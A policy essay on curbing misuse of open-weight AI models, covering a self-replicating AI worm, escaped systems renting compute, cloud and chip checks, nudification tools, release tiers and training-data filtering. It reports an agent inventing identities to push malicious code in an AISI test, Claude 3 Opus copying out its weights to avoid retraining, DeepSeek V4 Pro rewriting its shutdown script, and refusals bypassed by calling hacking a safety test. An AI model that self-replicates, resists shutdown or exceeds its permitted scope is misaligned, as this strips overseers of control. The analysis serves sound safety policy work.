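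The worm never contacts a commercial AI service, so inference providers can't refuse it. Guan and colleagues also argue that it has no single point of control, because each captured GPU can support further attacks. But the worm depends on GPUs, and defenders can target those. In an office where only three machines have suitable GPUs, isolating those three should leave the other infected machines unable to plan new attacks. That would be harder in a research laboratory full of GPUs. The experiment also gives little evidence of how quickly defenders would notice the worm, since the researchers deliberately left out methods of hiding.

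Criminals already hijack other people's AI models to make money. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, October 2026) reports that the security company Symantec found an agent designed to run a whole cyberattack without human help. The agent takes over AI models that their owners have left exposed online and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026). People built the agent and collect the proceeds, so it isn't an escaped system, but an escaped system could get computing and money by the same method.

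### Can cloud companies stop the copies?

An escaped system that rents computers needs money. Air and colleagues estimate that running Qwen3.6-27B on rented hardware costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day for each copy. A very large model on 16 GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day. The more capable system would therefore have to earn or steal much more, and deal more with companies that might ask who it is.

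Every model in the RepliBench tests failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching picture of a forged identity document. AISI expected models to improve quickly as image generators improved, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of those models can invent identities. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an AISI test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up online identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found 19 actions outside the agents' permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs, and contained the incident within about an hour.

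A photograph is a weak check on its own. An AI system would find it harder to fake a bank account with a long history or a meeting in person, but it could still pay a human accomplice or use a stolen account.

Cloud checks can end the spread of an escaped AI system without catching every copy. Suppose each copy makes an average of three working copies before someone shuts it down, so the tenth generation has about 59,000. If cloud companies halve the average to 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58. If they reduce it to 0.8, the population dies out after an average of five copies, including the first. A weak system that averages 1.2 copies would die out if the checks stopped a quarter of them.

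This makes an escaped system unlike a ransomware gang, which can attack again even if its last attack was shut down. But to stop the system, the average number of new copies each copy makes has to fall below one everywhere it can run. If that average is 0.8 on rented machines and 1.5 on hijacked ones, cloud checks only confine the system to hijacked machines, where it keeps spreading.

Stopping an escaped AI on a hijacked machine depends on the owner noticing it. Air and colleagues list signs such as a transfer of about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model, unusual GPU use and a new program serving an AI model, but all of these are routine at an AI company. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At an hour each, one copy could make 240 others in that time if it found enough suitable servers. It probably wouldn't find that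 many, because few servers on the internet have the necessary GPUs, though the number is growing.

There is less reason to fear that the copies would soon evolve into something harder to stop. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce with inherited variation. Small ones could, but random changes to their weights broke them, and populations either deteriorated or switched mutation off. The one ordinary language model in the tests could not pass on its full competence. Copies of an escaped system would therefore probably share the same weights and many of the same weaknesses, even if each installed itself differently.

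Checks in chips would add little. A chip that ran only approved models would still run an unaltered copy of an approved open model, whether or not a person was in charge of it. A chip licence on a hijacked server would belong to the server's rightful owner, so the authority would have no reason to withdraw it until someone discovered the intrusion.

### Do open weights make escape more likely?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models. They see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than a closed release does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. The 2026 incidents are consistent with their position. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the ones that exceeded their limits at AISI were all closed. In both cases the testers had turned off the usual filters.

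*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, takes the opposite view. It argues that even if Anthropic and its competitors keep their own systems under control, many other people will deploy powerful open models, often with few or no precautions, and that one careless operator might start something nobody can stop.

Public weights also remove the first step of an escape, which is getting past the developer's security to copy the model. Anyone, including an AI agent, can download them. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, instead of copying them from the first machine. Hugging Face could have prevented this by removing the model, but most successful agents copied the weights directly and would not have been affected.

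Tse and colleagues are right that there is no evidence from actual escapes, but neither open nor closed models have escaped, so this can't settle much. The argument about the first step is strong without such evidence. If two models are equally capable and have the same tendencies, the one with public weights is easier to copy and more people will run it. But open models aren't necessarily the most likely to escape, because the most capable systems are closed and have been the ones causing incidents.

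To spread, a system must also try to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition. They also note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open model, resisted one form of human control by rewriting its shutdown script in some test runs, but it didn't try to spread. Experiments comparing how often open and closed models try to copy themselves in ordinary use would be more useful than further demonstrations that they can do so when told to.

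In an exchange quoted in the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, said that by the time an open model became dangerous, much stronger closed systems would probably find and stop anyone misusing it. The essay objects that this would require close surveillance of AI users around the world, which no country could impose alone and which many people would rightly fear. Kokotajlo's prediction also depends on a large gap in ability between closed and open models. Recent hacking tests suggest that open models lag by four to eight months. That might be a large enough gap if AI is improving very fast, but it would leave little time to build a worldwide monitoring system.

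Deliberate release is a nearer danger. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. A worm started by a criminal doesn't depend on the model having a motive of its own, and open weights clearly help the criminal. The Qwen models often refused Air and colleagues' hacking instructions, but describing the task as a competition or a safety test could overcome these refusals.

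### Why governments are out of reach

A government can avoid every enforcement point described so far. It can save a copy of a model before a hosting site removes it and have its engineers strip the refusals, or it can train its own model. It can order domestic cloud companies to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. It may be able to use domestic chips, as China can with Huawei's, if foreign ones come with a check it dislikes. It can also synthesize DNA itself instead of ordering it from a supplier.

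Cost is no obstacle for a government either. At $3 an hour each, the 16 GPUs needed to run a very large open model cost about $420,000 a year. A government that already owns a few hundred GPUs could run several copies for its hackers without anyone outside knowing.

Outside enforcement has some effect on governments that rely on other countries' companies. A small state with no large data centre may have to rent computing power from an American or Chinese company, and even well-equipped state hackers sometimes use a commercial service, as in the LAMEHUG case. Providers can refuse to serve these users and can warn their victims, but this can't contain a capable state.

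Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country can buy. They can slow the training of leading models, which takes a very large number of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. A government that wanted an open model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would need to process 100 billion tokens a day. A server with eight GPUs that processes 20,000 tokens a second can handle 1.7 billion a day, so 58 servers would be enough. They would contain 464 GPUs, about a fifth of the 2,300 that Tan describes one Chinese company renting.

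This supports the February essay's claim that export controls are far from a sufficient defence against AI-assisted repression. The essay says that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi for surveillance, and quotes the political scientist Jennifer Lind's view that the controls have spurred Chinese innovation. The controls may still be worthwhile for slowing the development of new models, but they can't take away finished ones.

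Treaties and deterrence address the government's choices more directly. States could agree not to use AI for particular attacks. Inspectors could check large data centres, but 16 GPUs in an army building would be almost impossible to find, so limits on large training runs are easier to verify than limits on the use of a downloaded model. Deterrence depends on the attacker expecting to be identified and punished. When every state can download the model, investigators can infer little about the attacker from the model itself. They have to rely on other evidence, such as the servers used in the attack, informants' reports, and who benefited.

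### Fraud and fake images from a home computer

A small model can write a convincing scam message posing as a bank or a lonely stranger, even if it can't find unknown vulnerabilities. At 50 tokens a second, a home graphics card can generate a 200-token message in four seconds, or 21,600 a day. No cloud company is involved, and a chip rule aimed at models with more than 100 billion weights would not apply.

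Labelling AI-generated content doesn't help much here. Tse and colleagues explain that a company serving a closed model can add a watermark or other marker to all of the model's output, but someone running an open model can leave the marker out or remove whatever the developer built in. Recipients therefore can't infer anything from a missing label, and people who trust labels too much may be easier to fool.

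But the scammer still has to deliver the messages and collect the money, and both are often easier to control than the writing. Email and phone companies can limit bulk sending, and banks can delay unusual transfers or freeze the accounts that receive them. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) traced purchases of medicines, fake luxury goods and software advertised in spam, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the products. Sellers could replace a website much more easily than a bank. This finding applies less well to scams paid in cryptocurrency or through the accounts of recruited helpers, because the scammer then has many more ways to collect.

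Making fake sexual images depends even less on outsiders, because the abuser may never ask for money. The usual method is to adjust an open image model with a small file, called a LoRA, that makes it reproduce a particular person or style. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people, mostly on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. *Deepfakes on Demand* describes its count as a small part of the problem, since it excludes privately shared models and each download can produce any number of images.

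Blocking unskilled users prevents much more harm from "undressing" apps than from bioweapons or hacking. Most novices who try to make a virus will fail anyway, but almost anyone with a working app will succeed, so stopping an attempt usually prevents a harm. Suppose 1,000 people would make such images, 900 with an app or website and 100 with a model at home. If companies shut down the apps and websites and a third of the 900 find another way, 400 people still make images. That is 60 per cent fewer, even though the measure does nothing about the original 100.

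### What hosting sites have and haven't removed

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, but it removed only some of the hundreds of celebrity deepfake tools that journalists found there in 2025. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained. One user had more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a top American judge. None had an age check. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified in 2025 still appeared to have accounts.

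Moderators could easily find these tools. Their filenames showed that they were meant for BigLust, a model known mainly for pornography, and many of their subjects are famous, so a search for "BigLust" alongside a list of public figures would probably find much of the collection. Tools aimed at private individuals are harder to recognise, because a moderator may have no way of knowing whether a name belongs to a real person or whether that person consented.

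Hugging Face has more control over models that people run on its own site, through a feature called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces with one plain request to make the woman in an AI-generated picture topless. Seven of the nine models complied. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces the report audited showed any sign of checking their output.

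AI Forensics also set up Spaces and monitored what people asked for. Of all requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those (about 60 per cent of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Among the sexual requests, 6.7 per cent concerned a minor. A filter that blocked every attempt to undress a person would therefore inconvenience few legitimate users of these editors, unlike filters that hinder biologists and security researchers.

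In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images, and found some that do. Moderators could run this kind of test on every new Space before publication. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) had already sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review these tools received before they went public.

The site's users also help one another choose undressing services. AI Forensics found posts that rank the services by price and by how well they preserve the victim's face. Deleting these posts would leave the services running, but newcomers would have more trouble choosing one.

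### App stores, payment companies and criminal law

Apple and Google decide which apps appear in their stores, and most people don't know how to install an app from anywhere else. So far the companies have used this power poorly. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nude deepfakes. Developers advertise the apps as a way to make friends laugh, so a reviewer can't rely on the description and has to try making a nude deepfake, as the researchers did by hand.

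Payment processors have forced at least one large removal of models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that Civitai had banned models of real people under this pressure, and that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If Civitai had held most of the 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, roughly one in seven moved to Hugging Face. That share is fairly low, but it may understate how much use moved, because people had most reason to save the popular models and other models may have gone to sites that nobody counted.

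The same pressure would be harder to apply to Hugging Face. Transformer reports that the company's revenue is running at $100 million a year, and a payment company would hesitate to cut off a business that size over a small part of its content. Payment companies can also enforce too broadly. A processor that wants to avoid scandal may push a site to ban lawful erotic art along with the deepfakes, and the artists can't appeal that decision to a court.

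Laws target the images more than the tools that make them. Sharing sexual images without consent is illegal in the United States and Britain, and making them is illegal in Britain and some American states. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images, including synthetic ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. According to Transformer, neither country was enforcing a ban on distributing the tools in June 2026, though Britain had passed one that was not yet implemented. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes European Union moves against "nudify" apps.

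A ban on tools would give hosting sites and app stores a reason to look for them before journalists find them. It would also help with child abuse material, because platforms find known abuse images by comparing files with a database of digital fingerprints, and a newly generated image isn't in it. If the model that makes the images is removed, people who don't already have a copy can't use it to make new ones that platforms would miss.

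Criminal law is almost the only outside measure left against people who run a small model on their own computer. Police can't see what a home computer produces, and usually learn of it when someone shares an image, a victim complains or an investigator gets into a private group. Even a small chance of prosecution may deter a teenager who thinks an undressing app is a joke, especially if the school explains the law beforehand. It will deter far fewer of the people who trade child abuse material, since they already risk prison for possessing it.

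## The alternatives: restricting release and strengthening society's defences

Outside enforcers can do little about a small model on a home computer, or about someone who already has a copy of a large model with its safeguards removed. It would be simpler if dangerous weights never became public, or if the models lacked the dangerous knowledge. Another possibility is to accept that everyone will eventually have these models and strengthen society's defences against their misuse.

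### Is anything a catch-all?

Keeping weights private is meant to guard against every threat, since nobody can strip the safeguards from a model they can't download. In practice it covers only one company's model. Other companies can publish theirs, thieves can steal weights, and customers can misuse a closed service, as the scientists whom Anthropic blocked may have done. A worldwide ban on publishing models above some level of ability would cover much more, but everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would still have them, and a government could break the ban in secret.

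No candidate therefore covers every dangerous use. Restricting release is more like a very strong hedge. It can stop nearly everyone from getting an unsupervised copy of the newest and most capable models, for as long as every developer able to build such a model cooperates.

### How developers decide what to publish

DeepSeek, which says it will keep publishing weights, set out its conditions in December 2026. It rates each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers:

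| Tier | Ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis must also show a documented safety margin |

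A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable, and the safety margin is how far the model's remaining risk is from that outcome. For L2 models, the company must also consider a staged release and prioritise safeguards that keep working after the model is downloaded. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

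Testing without guardrails is an improvement because the tested model is closer to the one people download. But an attacker can also fine-tune the model, which may bring out abilities that the official version doesn't show. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for top-tier models. Without that analysis, outsiders would have to take the company's word that the margin exists. DeepSeek's ethics committee consists mainly of its own staff. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

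Tse and colleagues propose a similar approach that bases release decisions on three risk zones. A developer can publish a green model because the risk is acceptable even if someone strips its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can't undo the release, and only the rest of society can respond.

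The yellow zone allows a wide range of releases. Tse and colleagues count GLM-5.3's two weeks of access for selected partners as staged access, even though the model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

A staged release could be much slower and could stop at any point. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American open-model developer Thinking Machines, describes giving a small group access through a programming interface, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. In the meantime, customers can fine-tune the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. A hospital could adapt the model to its own notes this way, but it would have to send them to the company. If someone trained the model for extortion, the company could notice and close the account.

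### Small steps that add up

Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines assessed whether they would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models provide, so the company published the weights.

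This is a sensible test of marginal risk for a single release, but each release changes the comparison for the next one. If DeepSeek's tiers had applied to every developer in 2026, a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits would have been in L3, the strictest tier, in April. By September GLM-5.3 was public, so a new model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 would have been in L1, the most lenient tier, despite being nearly as dangerous as the April model.

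Comparing models only by ability also misses changes in who can use them. A model with 30 billion weights that was nearly as capable as GLM-5.2 would be L1, because stronger open models exist. Yet attackers could run it at home, avoiding cloud companies' checks. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's accessibility made harmful abilities easier to use, and other developers should do the same.

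One remedy is to measure every release against the level of risk on a fixed date. If developers may raise total risk by at most 20 per cent above its January level, and each release multiplies it by 1.05, three releases would pass and the fourth would bring the increase to almost 22 per cent. The fourth developer would complain that three competitors had used up the allowance, and somebody with authority over all four would have to settle the dispute. According to 程, DeepSeek records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model, but one company can't enforce a limit on the total.

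### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Only the developer decides what a model learns before its release, though a hosting site can delete the file afterwards. Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the text and practice exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

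That is a reduction of about a tenth, and the model still beat its predecessor. Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove, because finding a vulnerability is a lot like ordinary debugging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists hacking among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate from useful ones. A well-funded team could also restore the ability with further training, the method that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

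Biology is more promising because more of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts, such as the conditions under which a laboratory procedure works. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of text and others on collections without documents about dangerous biology.

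The filter first searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words and phrases. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the main collection, went straight into training. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. Another version, used for the last stage of training, had a small language model check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

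The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

The researchers tested how long this would last by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing method. Honest users who fine-tune a filtered model are therefore less likely to remove its safeguard by accident.

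However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, largely prevented this. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the right document may not need the model much, which limits the damage. A capable model might still help a novice understand the document.

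### What does it cost to put the knowledge back?

An attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates in a footnote that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing. The paper's own experiments removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering hurt the models' performance on viruses, and more so in larger models, but recovering it cost at most about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

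Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the treatment, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Performance on general text hardly changed, but performance on biology fell somewhat.

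| Defence | Model tested | What undid it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods applied after training | Various | At most several hundred steps in outside tests | Negligible |
| Filtering biology text | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 10,000 steps | $50 |
| Filtering virus proteins | 3 billion weights | 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre GPU | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering and suppressing medicine | 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | 5 cents |

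The five cents in the last row is a rough estimate that assumes the same price per calculation as the $50 attack. It is low mainly because the model is small and the test was different, so it doesn't show that suppression is worse than filtering. If suppression made the $50 attack 20 times as expensive, it would cost $1,000, close to the $1,200 it reportedly took to strip GLM-5.3. Again, only one person would have to pay.

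Collecting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than money, though. These prices apply only if the attacker already has the text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how hard collecting it would be. A novice who doesn't understand virology would struggle to choose the right papers, while a trained scientist would find it much easier. Filtering therefore probably helps most against novices working alone, until somebody publishes a model with the missing knowledge restored. A hosting site could preserve this benefit by removing such models, at least against people who don't look elsewhere.

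### One developer can undo the others' restraint

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company may withhold a model it considers too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one with hardly any testing. If ten companies could build such a model, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of withholding it for a year, there would be only about a 60 per cent chance that all ten did so.

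Withholding weights has some value even if one developer doesn't comply, because that developer may not have a comparable model yet. If nine companies keep their weights private and the tenth, which would release its own, is five months behind, society gets five months to prepare. Persuading the tenth company as well helps only until the next developer catches up. If that developer is a year behind the first nine, society gains another seven months.

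A law could bind unwilling companies. In the United States, MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail a government review would go well beyond the current voluntary review. European rules are stricter about process. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires developers of open models that pose systemic risk to test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A company that changes a model substantially can inherit the developer's duties. But none of these obligations forbids publishing weights.

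China matters most, because most of the leading open models come from there. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but evidently didn't regard GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models win China goodwill and customers. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for security and control. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support for open models might not last.

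In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. If publishing a general model's weights counted as such an export, the rule could become a partial release ban. But even if China stopped all new releases and the successors of Amazon's Ergo became the best open models, the gap between open models and the closed frontier would grow by only 84 days on Raschka's estimates. An agreement that also covered American companies would widen the gap much more.

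### Preparing for everyone to have the model

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that nobody can keep a given AI ability scarce for long. The first model with that ability is expensive to build, but better methods and cheaper chips soon let many more developers build one. If the cost falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $300 million today will cost about $11 million in three years. Stopping everyone who could afford to build one at that price would require very intrusive control over computing. Toner recommends using the time between an ability's first appearance and its general spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for that spread.

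*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts society's preparations by the stage at which they interrupt harm. For example, the threat of prosecution may deter a criminal from using a cloned voice to ask a company's accountant for money. If it doesn't, a rule that the accountant must call back on a known number can stop the payment. If the money goes out anyway, a bank can limit the loss by freezing the receiving account. These measures work equally well whether the voice came from an open model, a closed one or a human impersonator. The paper treats adaptation as a continuing cycle of assessing new risks, designing responses and putting them into practice.

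The weakness of this approach is that attackers may adapt faster than defenders. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to eight months, and many hospitals can't patch their systems in that time. The American policy on DNA screening takes full effect eleven months after its announcement, and new vaccine factories take years. If a defence takes a year to put in place and open models trail by five months, people are exposed for seven months. Holding back the model for another two weeks, as Z.ai did, would shorten this to about six and a half months.

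Toner's buffer also depends on somebody restricting release. If the first company to reach a dangerous ability published its weights the same day, there would be no buffer. The argument for adaptation is therefore a strong case against withholding models forever, but a much weaker one against withholding them for another six months. Tse and colleagues hold a compatible view, as they would let the acceptable level of ability rise as society becomes more resilient.

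Openness can also speed up the preparations, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators. But Thinking Machines acknowledges that every expansion of access for defenders also makes the models available to more people who might misuse them. Early access for vetted defenders eases this tension only for the organisations that get it.

### Comparing the three approaches

Some measures belong to more than one approach. DNA screening and software patches come from parties outside the developer, but they work whichever model an attacker uses, so the table lists them under society's defences.

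| | Restricting release | Checks at hosts, clouds and chips | Society's defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New models from developers who comply | Attackers who need the company that does the checking | Anyone using the defended route, with any model |
| Reversibility | A developer can publish later but can't take weights back | Companies can change most checks quickly, though not those in hardware | People can usually adjust or drop them |
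| Dependence on the developer | Complete | Small | Small, though early access helps |
| Speed | Immediate | Days for removing a file, years for new chips | Days for some software, years for vaccines |
| Cost | Lost research, competition and privacy | Errors and inconvenience for honest users | Large and continuing expense, much of it public |
| How it fails | Suddenly, when a comparable model becomes public | Gradually, as models shrink and attackers move | Unevenly, wherever people are unprepared |

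When a model's dangers are uncertain, developers have good reason to restrict it first, because they can release it later but can't take back published weights. If they wait six months and the model proves harmless, people have lost six months of its benefits. The argument is weaker for a model that adds little to what is already public. It also can't justify withholding everything indefinitely, because some danger always remains uncertain.

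The best approach also varies with the threat. Restriction is most valuable against biological weapons, because one successful attack could be catastrophic and new defences take years to build. For hacking, a short restriction may give makers of self-updating software enough time to prepare, but longer restrictions help hospitals only if the hospitals use the time to strengthen their defences. Restricting new models does almost nothing to prevent fake sexual images, since the models that make them are already public and run on home computers. Checks at hosting sites and app stores can still prevent many of these images.

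### When a hedge helps a fuller solution, and when it replaces one

A government that banned a dangerous model would need hosting sites to remove it and cloud companies to refuse to run it. Companies that already do this for a few models stripped of their safeguards would have the staff and software to enforce a wider ban, which can make that ban easier to introduce.

DNA screening suggests that a partial measure can also create political support for a law. Major American suppliers that already screen orders now want a law that binds their cheaper competitors. But voluntary screening began about twenty years ago, and it may have made a law seem less urgent.

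Experiments on climate policy have tested more directly whether a mild measure weakens support for a stronger one. In six experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019, support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a mild measure, signing households up for green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the mild measure would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. Christine Merk and colleagues had found no such effect in a 2016 experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned that technology might artificially cool the planet did more to cut emissions than those who didn't. A hedge doesn't always weaken support for stronger action, but it seems more likely to do so when people overestimate what it achieves. Supporters of a check on AI models should therefore publish its measured effect,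 even if it is small.

A more immediate problem is that release decisions may rely on safeguards that don't work. Yellow-zone releases depend partly on hosting platforms to limit misuse, and Hugging Face's record with sexual-image tools suggests that the platforms may not do so.

Effective checks can still do harm if they lead a developer to publish a model too early. In the earlier example, a new model would cause 87 incidents if it were available immediately, and defenders halve the danger every six months. A five-month delay reduces the total to about 49, and checks that prevent 17.5 per cent of misuse reduce it further, to 40. If the developer responds to the checks by publishing two months earlier, the total rises to about 50, slightly more than with the five-month delay alone. On these assumptions, the checks have the same effect as about seven weeks of delay, so publishing more than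 seven weeks earlier because of them would increase the number of incidents.

Partial measures can also compete with fuller ones for money and skilled people, though some hardly do. Deleting stripped models from Hugging Face, for example, doesn't use the people who design vaccines. But building a model check into AI chips would occupy hardware security engineers for years, and some of them could otherwise protect closed developers' weights from theft.
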